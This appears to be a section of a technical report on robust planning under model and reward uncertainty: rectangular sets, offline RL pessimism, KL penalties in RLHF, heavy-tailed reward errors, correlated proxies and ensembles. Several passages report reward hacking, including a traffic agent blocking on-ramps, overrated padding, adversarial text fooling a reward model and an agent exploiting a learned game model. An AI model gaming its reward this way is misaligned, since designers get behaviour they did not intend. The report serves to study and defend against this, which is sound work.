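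Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this method needs rectangularity in general. Their result covers closed convex sets, which contain every weighted average of their members. Backups give the correct worst-case return for every choice of rewards only if, for each choice, one model in the set is the worst in every state simultaneously. One can choose rewards that make any combination of extreme options, one from each state, the worst. The set must therefore contain every such combination and, because it is convex, all the combinations in between, which makes it rectangular by state.

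### Why coupled errors are hard to plan for

Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard. A fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems, such as finding certain routes through a network, that computer scientists widely believe have no fast general solution.

Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from one by Goh and coauthors, uses such a route problem. The problem is to decide whether a network of n places joined by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every place exactly once. In the proof, the places become states, and the agent has no choice of action. It starts at home, where it earns 1 per visit, and earns nothing elsewhere. The opponent sets the probability of taking each road, and these probabilities must sum to 1 over the roads into each place as well as over the roads out of it.

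The opponent lowers the return by keeping the agent away from home as long as possible. The extra condition makes the agent spend equal shares of time, in the long run, in all the places it keeps visiting, so the average trip home takes at most n steps. The return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). It equals this only if every trip takes exactly n steps, which requires a round trip through all n places. With five places and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 2.44 if such a round trip exists and higher if it does not. A fast way to compute worst-case returns would thus also give a fast way to solve the route problem.

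The extra condition couples the errors. Without it, the opponent could choose the transitions out of each state separately, and the problem could be solved with ordinary backups.

A short list of complete models, such as an ensemble, usually isn't rectangular either, because it leaves out models that combine transitions from different members at different states. The best policy may then need memory. Grand-Clément's notes give a small example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the two possible models disagree about which action leads to which state. With γ = 0.9, always taking the same action guarantees an expected return of only 0, and tossing a coin every time guarantees 2.37. Tossing a coin for the first choice only, then using the state reached to identify the true model, guarantees 4.29.

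### What independence costs over ten steps

Rectangular sets are convenient, but they allow the transition probabilities in every state to take their worst values at once. Consider a plan of ten steps, all of which must succeed, each with an estimated probability of 0.95. The plan's estimated chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. If the set is rectangular by state and allows each step's probability to be 0.05 lower, the worst-case chance is 0.90¹⁰, or 0.35. If only one of the ten steps can be worse, the worst-case chance is 0.95⁹ × 0.90, or 0.57. An agent that plans for the worst case and has a fallback plan that succeeds half the time would give up the ten-step plan under the rectangular set, but keep it if only one step could be worse.

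Which figure is more reasonable depends on where the errors come from. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.025, a given step has a 2.3% chance of being at least 0.05 worse than estimated, and the chance that all ten are is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. If all ten steps instead share one such error, the chance that they are all at least 0.05 worse is still 2.3%, and 0.35 is a sensible figure to plan with. The rectangular set has to allow for a shared error because it is defined without assuming any particular source of error.

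*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric version of the argument against rectangular sets. A rectangular set is like a cube, and its corners are the models in which every error is as large as possible. A set that limits the combined size of the errors is more like a ball, which has no corners. In ten dimensions, a ball fills only about 0.25% of the cube around it. Li and colleagues add that, when data are plentiful, the smallest set that contains the true model with a given confidence is an ellipsoid, which is not rectangular. A designer who encloses the ellipsoid in a rectangular set keeps the guarantee but plans against many models that the data have made implausible.

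### Recent work on coupled sets

Kumar and colleagues study the ball-shaped sets directly. In the ten-step plan, such a set might require the squares of the ten reductions to sum to at most 0.05². In the worst case, all ten reductions are then equal, at about 0.016 each, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.51. Their main observation is that a ball is a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the total error among the state-action pairs. The opponent can first divide the error and then solve a rectangular problem.

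Kumar and colleagues also argue that the general hardness proof does not apply to ball-shaped uncertainty sets, because it encodes a difficult problem in a set's many flat faces and a ball has none. This removes one reason to think that these sets are intractable, but it doesn't show that a fast exact method exists, and they say only "potentially tractable".

Shared factors help less than one might hope. When rewards depend only on the current state and action, backups work for these sets, but Grand-Clément and colleagues showed that every policy then has the same worst-case return as if all state-action pairs were independent. In the ten-step plan, for example, if all the steps share one unknown success probability between 0.90 and 1, the lowest value is the worst for every step, so the plan's worst-case chance of success is again 0.35. Coupling makes the worst case milder only if an error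 that does damage in one place limits the damage elsewhere. When rewards also depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single shared factor. Grand-Clément found the proof with help from OpenAI's ChatGPT.

The most relevant results for ensembles are in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). Evaluating a policy against a finite list of models is easy, since one can compute its return under each model and take the worst. But Kitamura and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard. With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the discounted total is at most 10, and even getting within 3.6 of the best worst-case total is NP-hard.

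A common shortcut is to improve the policy in small steps, each time reducing its cost under whichever model is currently worst. Several papers, including an earlier one by Kitamura, claimed that this always leads to a nearly optimal policy. The 2026 paper refutes the claim with a counterexample that has two models, three states and two actions. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. A planner that starts at the second policy stays close to it, because any small change that lowers the cost under one model raises the worst-case cost by making the other model worse. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the shortcut does work if each policy has only one worst transition model, or if one of the worst-case models gives every action at least as high a cost as the others do.

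This failure makes planning against an ensemble less effective but no less safe, because the guarantee holds for every policy, including a badly optimised one. If the true model is in the list, the lowest of the computed returns is still a lower bound on what the policy will earn. The planner may have missed a policy with a much higher lower bound.

### Learning from a fixed set of data

The results so far take the uncertainty set as given. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) shows how to build the set from n recorded transitions and how good the resulting policy will be.

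The planner starts with a class of candidate models that must include the true one. It finds the candidate that makes the recorded transitions most probable, then keeps every candidate whose predictions are close to that one's on the recorded state-action pairs. To measure closeness, it takes the share of probability that the two models assign to different next states at each pair, squares it, and averages the squares over the data. The kept candidates form the uncertainty set, and the planner chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over them. A second version, which is generally easier to compute, keeps every candidate that fits the data almost as well as the best one.

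The permitted distance is proportional to ln(M)/n, apart from constants and the chosen confidence level, where M is the number of candidates and n is the amount of data. The set therefore shrinks as data accumulate. The distance grows slowly with the number of candidates, since going from a thousand to a million only doubles ln(M).

To judge the chosen policy π̂, pick any other policy π′ for comparison. If the true model is in the set,

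real return of π̂ ≥ W(π̂) ≥ W(π′).

The first inequality is the guarantee from the start of this section, and the second holds because π̂ has the highest worst-case return. The chosen policy π̂ can therefore fall short of π′ by at most the real return of π′ minus W(π′). This difference is how much the planner underestimates the return of π′, and it does not depend on how well the data cover π̂.

An ordinary planner, which chooses the policy that looks best in the single most likely model, lacks this protection. Its shortfall can be as large as the amount by which the model underrates π′ plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen policy. Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value makes the second amount large, as the optimizer's curse predicts. Earlier guarantees required data that covered all policies, because nobody knows in advance which one the planner will choose. Planning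 for the worst case removes the second amount, so the data only need to cover π′.

In the example from the earlier table, worst-case planning chose plan A, which has a guaranteed return of 10. If the learned model is true, plan B returns 14 and plan C returns 13. B's worst case is 2, so the theory allows A to fall short of B by up to 14 − 2 = 12. C's worst case is 8, so A can fall short of C by up to 13 − 8 = 5. The actual shortfalls are 4 against B and 3 against C.

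Uehara and Sun then bound the shortfall in terms of the data. With high probability it is at most a constant times

h² × √(C × ln(M)/n),

again leaving out the confidence level. Here h is the effective horizon, and C measures how well the data cover π′. It compares a candidate's average squared error on the states and actions that π′ visits with its average squared error on the data, and takes the largest such ratio over all candidates.

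C is never larger than the highest ratio between how often π′ visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. If π′ spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, this ratio is at least 10, and a C of 10 requires ten times as much data as a C of 1. C can be much smaller than the ratio, because a pair's absence from the data does no harm if the candidates are all right about it. The horizon matters more, since doubling h quadruples the bound, and bringing it back down takes 16 times as much data. The constant is unspecified, so the formula shows how the shortfall changes with the data but not how large it is for any particular robot or game.

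The bound holds for all comparison policies at once, so the planner does nearly as well as the best policy, with or without memory, that the data cover. If the data cover the optimal policy, the planner is nearly optimal, even if they cover nothing else. If the data come from running a trusted reference policy, C is at most 1 for that policy, and with enough data the new policy cannot be much worse than the reference. This is the second measure of success from the start of the report.

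The theorem covers how much data is needed but not how much computing time. The uncertainty set limits the average error over all the recorded pairs, so a model that is badly wrong in one state has to be more accurate elsewhere. Such a set is generally not rectangular, and the hardness results suggest that solving the planner's problem exactly could take impractically long. Uehara and Sun also offer a Bayesian method that is easier to compute. It repeatedly draws a model at random, in proportion to its plausibility given the data, and slightly improves the policy in that model. Its guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over environments drawn from the designer's assumed prior distribution.

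### From the worst case to a penalty

Searching for the worst model is often too slow, so many algorithms subtract a pessimism penalty from the reward and plan in a single learned model. For some rectangular sets, the two methods are equivalent. In the one-step example, the estimated value of the risky action was 9. The opponent could shift 0.2 of probability between outcomes whose values differed by 10, so the worst case was the estimate minus a penalty of 0.2 × 10, which is 7. Kumar and colleagues give a general formula for ball-shaped sets around each state-action pair. The worst-case return equals the return in the learned model minus a penalty for each visit to a pair. The penalty is proportional to the permitted error at that pair and to the spread of the state values.

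The spread depends on the policy and on the worst-case values, which the planner doesn't yet know. A simpler penalty uses the largest spread possible. With rewards between 0 and 1, no two states can differ in value by more than the effective horizon h, so the planner replaces the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − γ × h × u(s, a),

where u(s, a) is the largest share of probability that the learned model could have misplaced after action a in state s. If u is correct everywhere, the penalised return of any policy is a lower bound on its real return. At each visit, the misplaced probability can reduce the expected value of the next state by at most h × u(s, a), and the penalty covers that loss in full.

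This version can be extremely cautious. With a horizon of 50 and a possible error of 0.01, the penalty is 0.49 per step, almost half of the largest possible reward. If the values of the states differ by at most 5, a penalty of 0.049 would be enough. A designer can choose a smaller weight to make the planner less cautious, but the proof then applies only if the state values are known to differ by as little as that weight assumes.

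A penalty also requires a valid error limit for every state and action that the policy might visit, whereas Uehara and Sun's set requires only an average error over the data. They note that such limits are available for some special classes of model, but for neural networks, algorithms such as MOPO have to estimate them. The disagreement within an ensemble is one possible estimate, but it does not penalise errors that all the models share.

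Another approximation keeps the opponent but relaxes the limit on its choice of model. *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the algorithm RAMBO trains the model both to fit the data and to give the current policy a low return, with a weight λ on the second aim. In theory, the right λ keeps the model just inside the uncertainty set. RAMBO instead uses a fixed λ, chosen by hand for each task, so the model the policy trains against may be milder than the worst one in the set, or may be so extreme that it lies outside the set.

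## Proofs about planning for the worst reward, and the link to over-optimisation

Worst-case planning is simpler when the transition model is right and only the reward is in doubt, because a policy's occupancy measure F(s, a) is then the same whichever reward the opponent picks. Suppose that the proxy reward R(s, a) overrates each state-action pair by an amount e(s, a), and that the planner knows only that these errors belong to a set E. The lowest return that a policy could truly earn is then

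Σ F(s, a) R(s, a) − max over e in E of Σ F(s, a) e(s, a).

Planning for the worst reward is therefore the same as maximising the proxy return (the first sum) minus a penalty (the second). Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved this equivalence for sets that are rectangular by state. This penalty does not depend on the values of later states, unlike the penalty for transition errors.

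Their formula is simple when the squares of the errors in each state sum to at most α². The penalty for each visit to the state is then α times the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. If two actions score 5 and 4.8 and α is 1, always taking the first is worth 5 − 1 = 4 in the worst case, while choosing between them by a coin toss is worth 4.9 − 0.71 = 4.19. Using a penalty is also faster than searching for the worst case at every backup. On a 5×5 grid with uncertain rewards and transitions, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds with a penalty and in 54.8 seconds with the search.

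A penalty changes the plan only if it is larger for some policies than for others. If the proxy reward could be wrong by up to the same amount at each state-action pair independently, the worst case lowers every policy's return by the same amount. The worst-case planner then picks the same policy as a planner that maximises the proxy. The set of plausible rewards is useful only if it allows larger errors where the proxy is less reliable.

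### The reward errors that a KL penalty covers

The equivalence also works in reverse. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka proved in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) that maximising the proxy return minus any convex penalty on the occupancy measure gives the same value as a game against an opponent who may choose any reward but is penalised for moving it away from the proxy. The resulting policy is optimal, without the occupancy penalty, for the reward that the opponent chooses. A penalty that developers added for some other reason, such as stable training, therefore also protects against some reward errors.

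The most common case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models. Developers fit a reward model to human comparisons of responses, then train the language model to write responses that score highly. To keep it close to a reference policy π₀, usually the model before this stage, they subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

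where y is a response, π(y) is its probability under the new policy and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which errors this penalty covers. With each response treated as a single action, they are the errors e(y) for which

Σ π₀(y) exp(e(y)/β) ≤ 1.

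The guarantee follows from Jensen's inequality, by which an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. Under the new policy, the average of e(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals β times the average of log[π₀(y) exp(e(y)/β)/π(y)]. By the inequality, the second average is at most the logarithm of the sum above, which is at most zero. The reward model therefore overrates the new policy by at most β × KL(π‖π₀) on average, and the true return is at least the penalised proxy return. The worst error in the set is e(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is larger for responses whose probability the new policy raises more relative to π₀.

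Suppose that β is 0.1, that 1% of the reference policy's responses contain padding, and that the reward model overrates padded responses by 1 and scores the rest correctly. The sum is then 0.99 + 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 221, so this error is far outside the set. The true return can fall short of the penalised proxy return by up to 0.1 × log 221 = 0.54. An overrating of 1 would be within the set only if padded responses made up at most 0.005% of the reference policy's responses. With padding still at 1%, raising β to 1 cuts the possible shortfall to 0.02, but it also keeps the language model much closer to where it started.

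So the set contains large errors only on responses that the reference policy almost never gives. Its shape depends on β and the reference policy, not on evidence about where the reward model goes wrong. The set is most likely to leave out errors involving flaws that are already fairly common before training, such as padding or flattery. It can also include errors that nobody suspects. In a small grid world where an agent earned 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping into water, Brekelmans and colleagues found that the worst reward function in the set gave less reward for moving towards the pill and more for moving towards the water.

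### Errors with heavy tails

Heavy-tailed errors lie outside the set however strong the penalty is, because the average of exp(e(y)/β) under the reference policy is infinite for every β. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that exp(tx) times this chance grows without limit for every positive t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy return and arbitrarily small KL divergence. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

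When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score while staying close to the reference policy by very rarely giving extremely overrated responses. Suppose that, under the reference policy, the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. A new policy that copies the reference policy 99% of the time, and otherwise gives responses with errors above 1,000, raises the average score by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead gives responses with errors above a million, but only 0.001% of the time, the gain is still about 15 and the divergence falls to 0.0003. With an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, the divergence is about 10 in both cases.

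When errors are heavy-tailed and true values are not, these policies end up no better than the reference policy. But if errors and true values are independent and both light-tailed, and true values have no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true return without limit.

Kwa and colleagues found the same difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors in a simpler form of optimisation, which draws responses from the reference policy and keeps only those that score above a threshold. Under somewhat stricter conditions, light-tailed errors let the average true value of the kept responses grow without limit as the threshold rises. With heavy-tailed errors, that average returns to the reference policy's average, because a very high score nearly always comes from a huge error. If errors and true values are independent, selection cannot lower the average true value at any finite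 threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold therefore helps at first, but the gain later disappears, which is a mild form of over-optimisation.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The scores of random text and of ordinary chatbot responses mostly looked close to a normal distribution, though one test did not rule out heavy tails. They then searched for text that Starling scored too highly. The best example they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and had a probability of e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under the reference chatbot. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, a very small gain for a KL divergence of 13.35.

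This is reassuring about those two models, both small by current standards. It is weaker evidence about the positive theorem, because Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of true quality. A bounded reward, such as the 0 or 1 from an automated checker, also rules out the unlimited gains, but not ordinary reward hacking, as the earlier example of a checker that accepts wrong answers showed.

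### When to stop optimising

Over-optimisation also occurs with small, bounded errors. Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. In a finite MDP, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and every reward function is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy's occupancy measure in the direction of the proxy reward until it meets a face, then along that face. Each turn takes its path further from the proxy's direction, and the true return may eventually start to fall.

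The cleaning robot example illustrates this with three cleaning probabilities instead of a full occupancy measure. Suppose the true reward for cleaning each room is 1, but the proxy reward is 2 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and −0.5 for the kitchen. The robot starts by cleaning each room with probability 0.5.

| Stage of training | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
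| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Attic reaches its limit | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 2.56 | 2.125 |
| Bedroom reaches its limit | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 2.25 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The proxy return rises throughout, while the true return peaks at 2.25 and then drops.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from an uncertainty set that contains every reward within an angle θ of the proxy. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy, the policy starts to do worse on some reward in the set as soon as φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The planner can detect this without knowing the true reward, and it stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the highest possible rate. For the robot, the angle between the two rewards is 51 degrees, so sin θ is 0.78. The rate on the second leg is only 0.49 of the maximum, so the rule stops training when the attic reaches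 its limit. The robot avoids the final drop to 2 but also misses the peak.

If the rate of gain falls steadily during training, as it does in steepest ascent, this is the point on the path with the highest worst-case return. The rule prevented over-optimisation in all the simulated MDPs, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true reward lies outside the assumed angle θ, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

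A planner that is free to leave the path can find the policy with the best worst-case return over the whole set. The objective is again a proxy return minus a penalty. The penalty is proportional to tan θ and to the size of the part of the occupancy measure at right angles to the proxy. This part doesn't affect the proxy return but may raise or lower the true return.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

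The angle between two rewards treats all state-action pairs alike, including those that no sensible policy would visit. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the two rewards only on the behaviour that designers have in mind when they write a proxy. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave roughly as human drivers do. An agent that optimised average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic ran freely while the cars on the ramps never moved.

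Multiplying a policy's occupancy measure by 1−γ makes it sum to 1, so it gives the share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair, and the return becomes an average reward per step. The reference policy's distribution is μ₀. The normalised proxy Z is the proxy reward after subtracting its average under μ₀ and dividing by its standard deviation, and T is the true reward normalised in the same way. The proxy is r-correlated if the average of Z × T under μ₀ is r, for some r above zero. Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. This is less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable.

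Their theorem limits how bad the new policy can be. Let μ be its distribution and P its normalised proxy return, meaning the average of Z under μ. Measured in standard deviations of the true reward, its improvement over the reference policy is at least

(1/r) × [P − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average under μ₀ of (μ/μ₀ − 1)². The paper's method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises the part in square brackets, and it reduced reward hacking in the paper's simulated tasks.

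The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL when a policy makes rare cases common. Suppose a policy spends half its time on something that the reference policy does 1% of the time. The KL divergence is 1.6 and χ² is 24. If the reference policy does it only 0.01% of the time, KL rises to 3.9 and χ² to about 2,500. In the example with the 1/t³ tail, KL falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme, while χ² rises from 100,000 to 100 million. An error with standard deviation σ under the reference policy can inflate a new policy's gain by at most σ√χ². A chi-squared penalty can therefore limit the inflation from a heavy-tailed error, provided that the error has finite variance.

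ORPO also compares the states that policies reach, not just the actions they take. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but over time this moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to give a bound like theirs. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the distinction disappears because the response is the only action.

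### The worst reward with a given correlation

ORPO's bound is valid but could be higher. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) treats every reward with correlation r as possible and plans for the worst one. Its uncertainty set contains every reward T, normalised to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under μ₀, for which the average of Z × T is r. Fixing the average and variance loses no generality, because shifting or rescaling the true reward does not change which policy is best.

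The first difficulty is that the set describes averages under the reference policy, but planning requires an average under the new one. A change of measure solves this. Let L = μ/μ₀ be the time the new policy spends on each pair divided by the time the reference policy spends on it. The average of T under the new policy then equals the average of L × T under the reference policy. Because T averages zero under the reference policy, this also equals the average of (L − 1) × T under that policy.

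Liu and colleagues find the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers, but one can also reach it by splitting each factor into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder:

- L − 1 = P × Z + D, where D is uncorrelated with Z. The variance of L − 1 is χ², so the variance of D is χ² − P².
- T = r × Z + N, where N is uncorrelated with Z and has variance 1 − r².

Multiplying these and averaging under μ₀ gives rP plus the average of D × N. The opponent controls only N. It does the most damage by making N proportional to −D, so the worst reward is

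T* = r × Z − √(1 − r²) × D/√(χ² − P²).

This reward follows the proxy only as far as the correlation requires. Otherwise it is low wherever the new policy spends more time than the proxy can account for. The return under T* is

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²),

and the planner chooses the policy that maximises it. The reference policy scores zero under every reward in the set, so this quantity is also the guaranteed improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward. Geometrically, it is the angle formula of Karwowski and colleagues again, with r as the cosine of the angle and with each pair weighted by how often the reference policy visits it.

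If r = 0.4 and the normalised proxy return is 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.917 × √(χ² − 4). This is positive only while χ² is below 4/0.84, or about 4.76. Here χ² must be at least 4, because the variance of D cannot be negative.

To put invented figures on the traffic example, suppose that under the reference policy traffic is fast 10% of the time, with a normalised proxy score of 3, and slow otherwise, with a score of −1/3. The fast 10% is made up of 9% when the road is clear and 1% when cars are blocking a ramp, and both get the same proxy score. A new policy with fast traffic 70% of the time therefore has a proxy return of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1/3 = 2, no matter how much of that time cars are blocking the ramp.

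| Share of time with a blocked ramp | χ² | Guaranteed by ORPO's bound | Guaranteed by max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.00 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 15% | 4.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 9.88 | −2.20 | −1.42 |
| 70% | 48.1 | −10.89 | −5.29 |

The guarantee is strongest for a policy that blocks ramps in the same proportion of fast cases as before, and it disappears if the policy blocks ramps more than about 15% of the time. In this example, the worst reward assigns −7.5 to a blocked ramp and 2.2 to a clear road. This reward still has a correlation of 0.4 with the proxy because blocked ramps are so rare under the reference policy.

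The two bounds reach zero at the same divergence, P²/(1 − r²), so max-min planning does not enlarge the safe region. It does guarantee a larger improvement than ORPO inside that region and a smaller loss outside it. Laidlaw and colleagues construct small problems in which some policy beats the reference policy on both the proxy and the true reward, yet their bound is never positive. Max-min planning cannot guarantee an improvement in these problems either, so the cautious choice is to keep the reference policy.

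Designers must also supply the correlation r, which they cannot measure without some knowledge of the true reward. Assuming too low a value is safe but more restrictive than necessary. Assuming 0.9 when the true value is 0.4 raises the apparent limit on χ² from 4.76 to 21, and the policy that spends 30% of its time blocking ramps then appears to be a guaranteed improvement.

Liu and colleagues offer a second version for designers who know more about what the true reward depends on. It considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. This restriction excludes many strange rewards and makes the worst-case reward easier to inspect. If the true reward depends on a feature missing from the list, this guarantee no longer applies.

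### States that the reference policy never visits

Both guarantees require the new policy to avoid every state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. A correlation is an average over the reference policy's visits, so a pair with no visits does not affect it. The true reward there could be −1,000 or −1,000,000 without changing r. In the formula, L divides by zero and χ² becomes infinite, so the guaranteed improvement is minus infinity. If human drivers never blocked a ramp, the correlation between speed and short commutes would not reflect how bad blocked ramps are.

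Some of the most damaging exploits are probably of this kind, because an optimiser can find behaviour that nobody thought of. An exact planner would reject all such behaviour, including any that is truly better.

Real planners are inexact because they have to estimate L. Both methods train a classifier to distinguish the two policies' state-action pairs, then calculate the ratio from its output. For a pair that the reference policy never visits, the estimate should grow without limit, but a partly trained classifier gives a moderate number, which makes the penalty far too small. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO policies still visited such pairs for this reason, so they trained the classifier for longer. Their bound on its average error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data.

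Language models avoid the division by zero, because they give nearly every possible text some probability, but the numbers can be just as useless. If the text that Kwa and colleagues found is used 1% of the time, KL is 13.35 and χ² is about 10⁵⁷⁸.

### Disagreement between several reward models

A single correlation does not show which responses the proxy gets wrong. Developers who train several reward models can see where the scores disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward R of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p given by the scores of the ensemble. An opponent may replace p with any other distribution Q but must pay β × KL(Q‖p). The effective reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

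min over Q of [average of R under Q + β × KL(Q‖p)].

To solve this, let Q* be the distribution proportional to p × exp(−R/β), which shifts weight towards low scores. Substituting it shows that the quantity in brackets equals β × KL(Q‖Q*) − β log E[exp(−R/β)], where E is the average under p. The first term is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The effective reward is therefore

−β log E[exp(−R/β)].

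Three common ways to combine reward models are special cases of this formula. It approaches the mean score as β grows, because the penalty for changing p becomes too large for the opponent to change it, and the minimum score as β shrinks to zero, because the opponent can then put all the weight on the lowest score. If p is a normal distribution, the formula is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

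Suppose that eight reward models give a response 5 and two give it 0. The mean is 4 and the minimum is 0.

| β | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −4.89 |

At β = 1, the opponent raises the weight on the two low scores from 20% to 97%. At β = 0.5, the variance formula gives −0.44, which is lower than any model's score. This is partly because the usual sample variance divides by one less than the number of models. Dividing by ten would give exactly 0 at β = 0.5, but still −4 at β = 0.25. The underlying problem is that the scores form two clusters, which is far from a normal distribution. One would also hope to see this pattern, with a few models scoring a response low and the rest scoring it high, when a policy exploits an error that most of the reward models share.

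Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula reacts strongly to a single low score when β is small. But the variance is hard to estimate too, with a typical error of 71% for five models. The team also sets the opponent's β equal to the strength of the KL penalty on the policy. This leaves one fewer setting to choose, but the two limit different things, and the derivation doesn't require them to be equal.

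The pessimism comes from the opponent, not from the uncertainty itself. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, β log E[exp(R/β)], by treating exp(R/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and applying Bayes' rule. At β = 1 it gives 4.78, which is higher than the mean of 4 that Bayesian average planning would use, so uncertainty raises the score.

Applying the effective reward separately to each response also makes the uncertainty set rectangular. Suppose one reward model scores a policy's answers to two questions 10 and 0, while another scores them 0 and 10. Taking the minimum score for each answer gives an average of 0, although the policy averages 5 under either model. This extra caution does not protect against errors that the reward models share.

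## Experiments that plan against many learned transition models

The guarantees for worst-case planning hold only if the uncertainty set contains the true model, and nobody can check this for a neural network. Only experiments can show whether a handful of learned models gives enough protection. Most of these experiments use video games or simulated robots, where researchers can run a policy both in the learned model and in the environment that the model imitates.

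### A game model in which monsters stop firing

Ha and Schmidhuber modelled a video game in which the agent has to survive as long as possible by dodging fireballs. One part of the model compressed each frame into 64 numbers. A recurrent network then predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. Both parts learned from 10,000 games played with random actions.

In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all during some simulated games. It could also move in a way that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy had access to the recurrent network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

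Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the model more random. A setting called the temperature controls how often the model produces outcomes to which it assigns low probability. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested each agent in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
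| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The gap shrinks from almost 1,900 steps to 277 at a temperature of 1, and at 1.15 the agent does better in the real game than in the model. Not all of the gap at low temperatures comes from exploitation. At 0.10 the model never produced the outcomes in which fireballs form, so the monsters never fired, regardless of what the agent did. Almost any policy would have scored very well in the model, and training gave the agent no incentive to learn to dodge.

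The randomness is added to the predictions of a single model, so this is not yet planning against a set of models. It prevents the agent from using tricks that need the model to respond in one exact way, but not from exploiting errors that the model makes at every temperature. Too much randomness also lowers the real score, as happened at a temperature of 1.30, and Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by playing the real game.

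### Ensembles of models

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single model with an ensemble. Its algorithm, ME-TRPO, alternates between the real environment (here a physics simulator) and the learned models. In most tasks, the agent first collects 3,000 steps of real experience. Several neural networks then train on all the experience so far, differing only in their starting weights and the order in which they receive the data. The policy improves in imagined runs, in which a randomly chosen network predicts each step. After every five policy updates, the algorithm checks whether the policy has improved under more than 70% of the networks. If the policy keeps failing this check, the agent collects more real data.

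ME-TRPO is closer to Bayesian average planning than to worst-case planning, because it predicts each step with a network picked uniformly at random. On six simulated robots, including a humanoid, it matched the performance of algorithms that learn without a transition model, using about a hundredth of the data.

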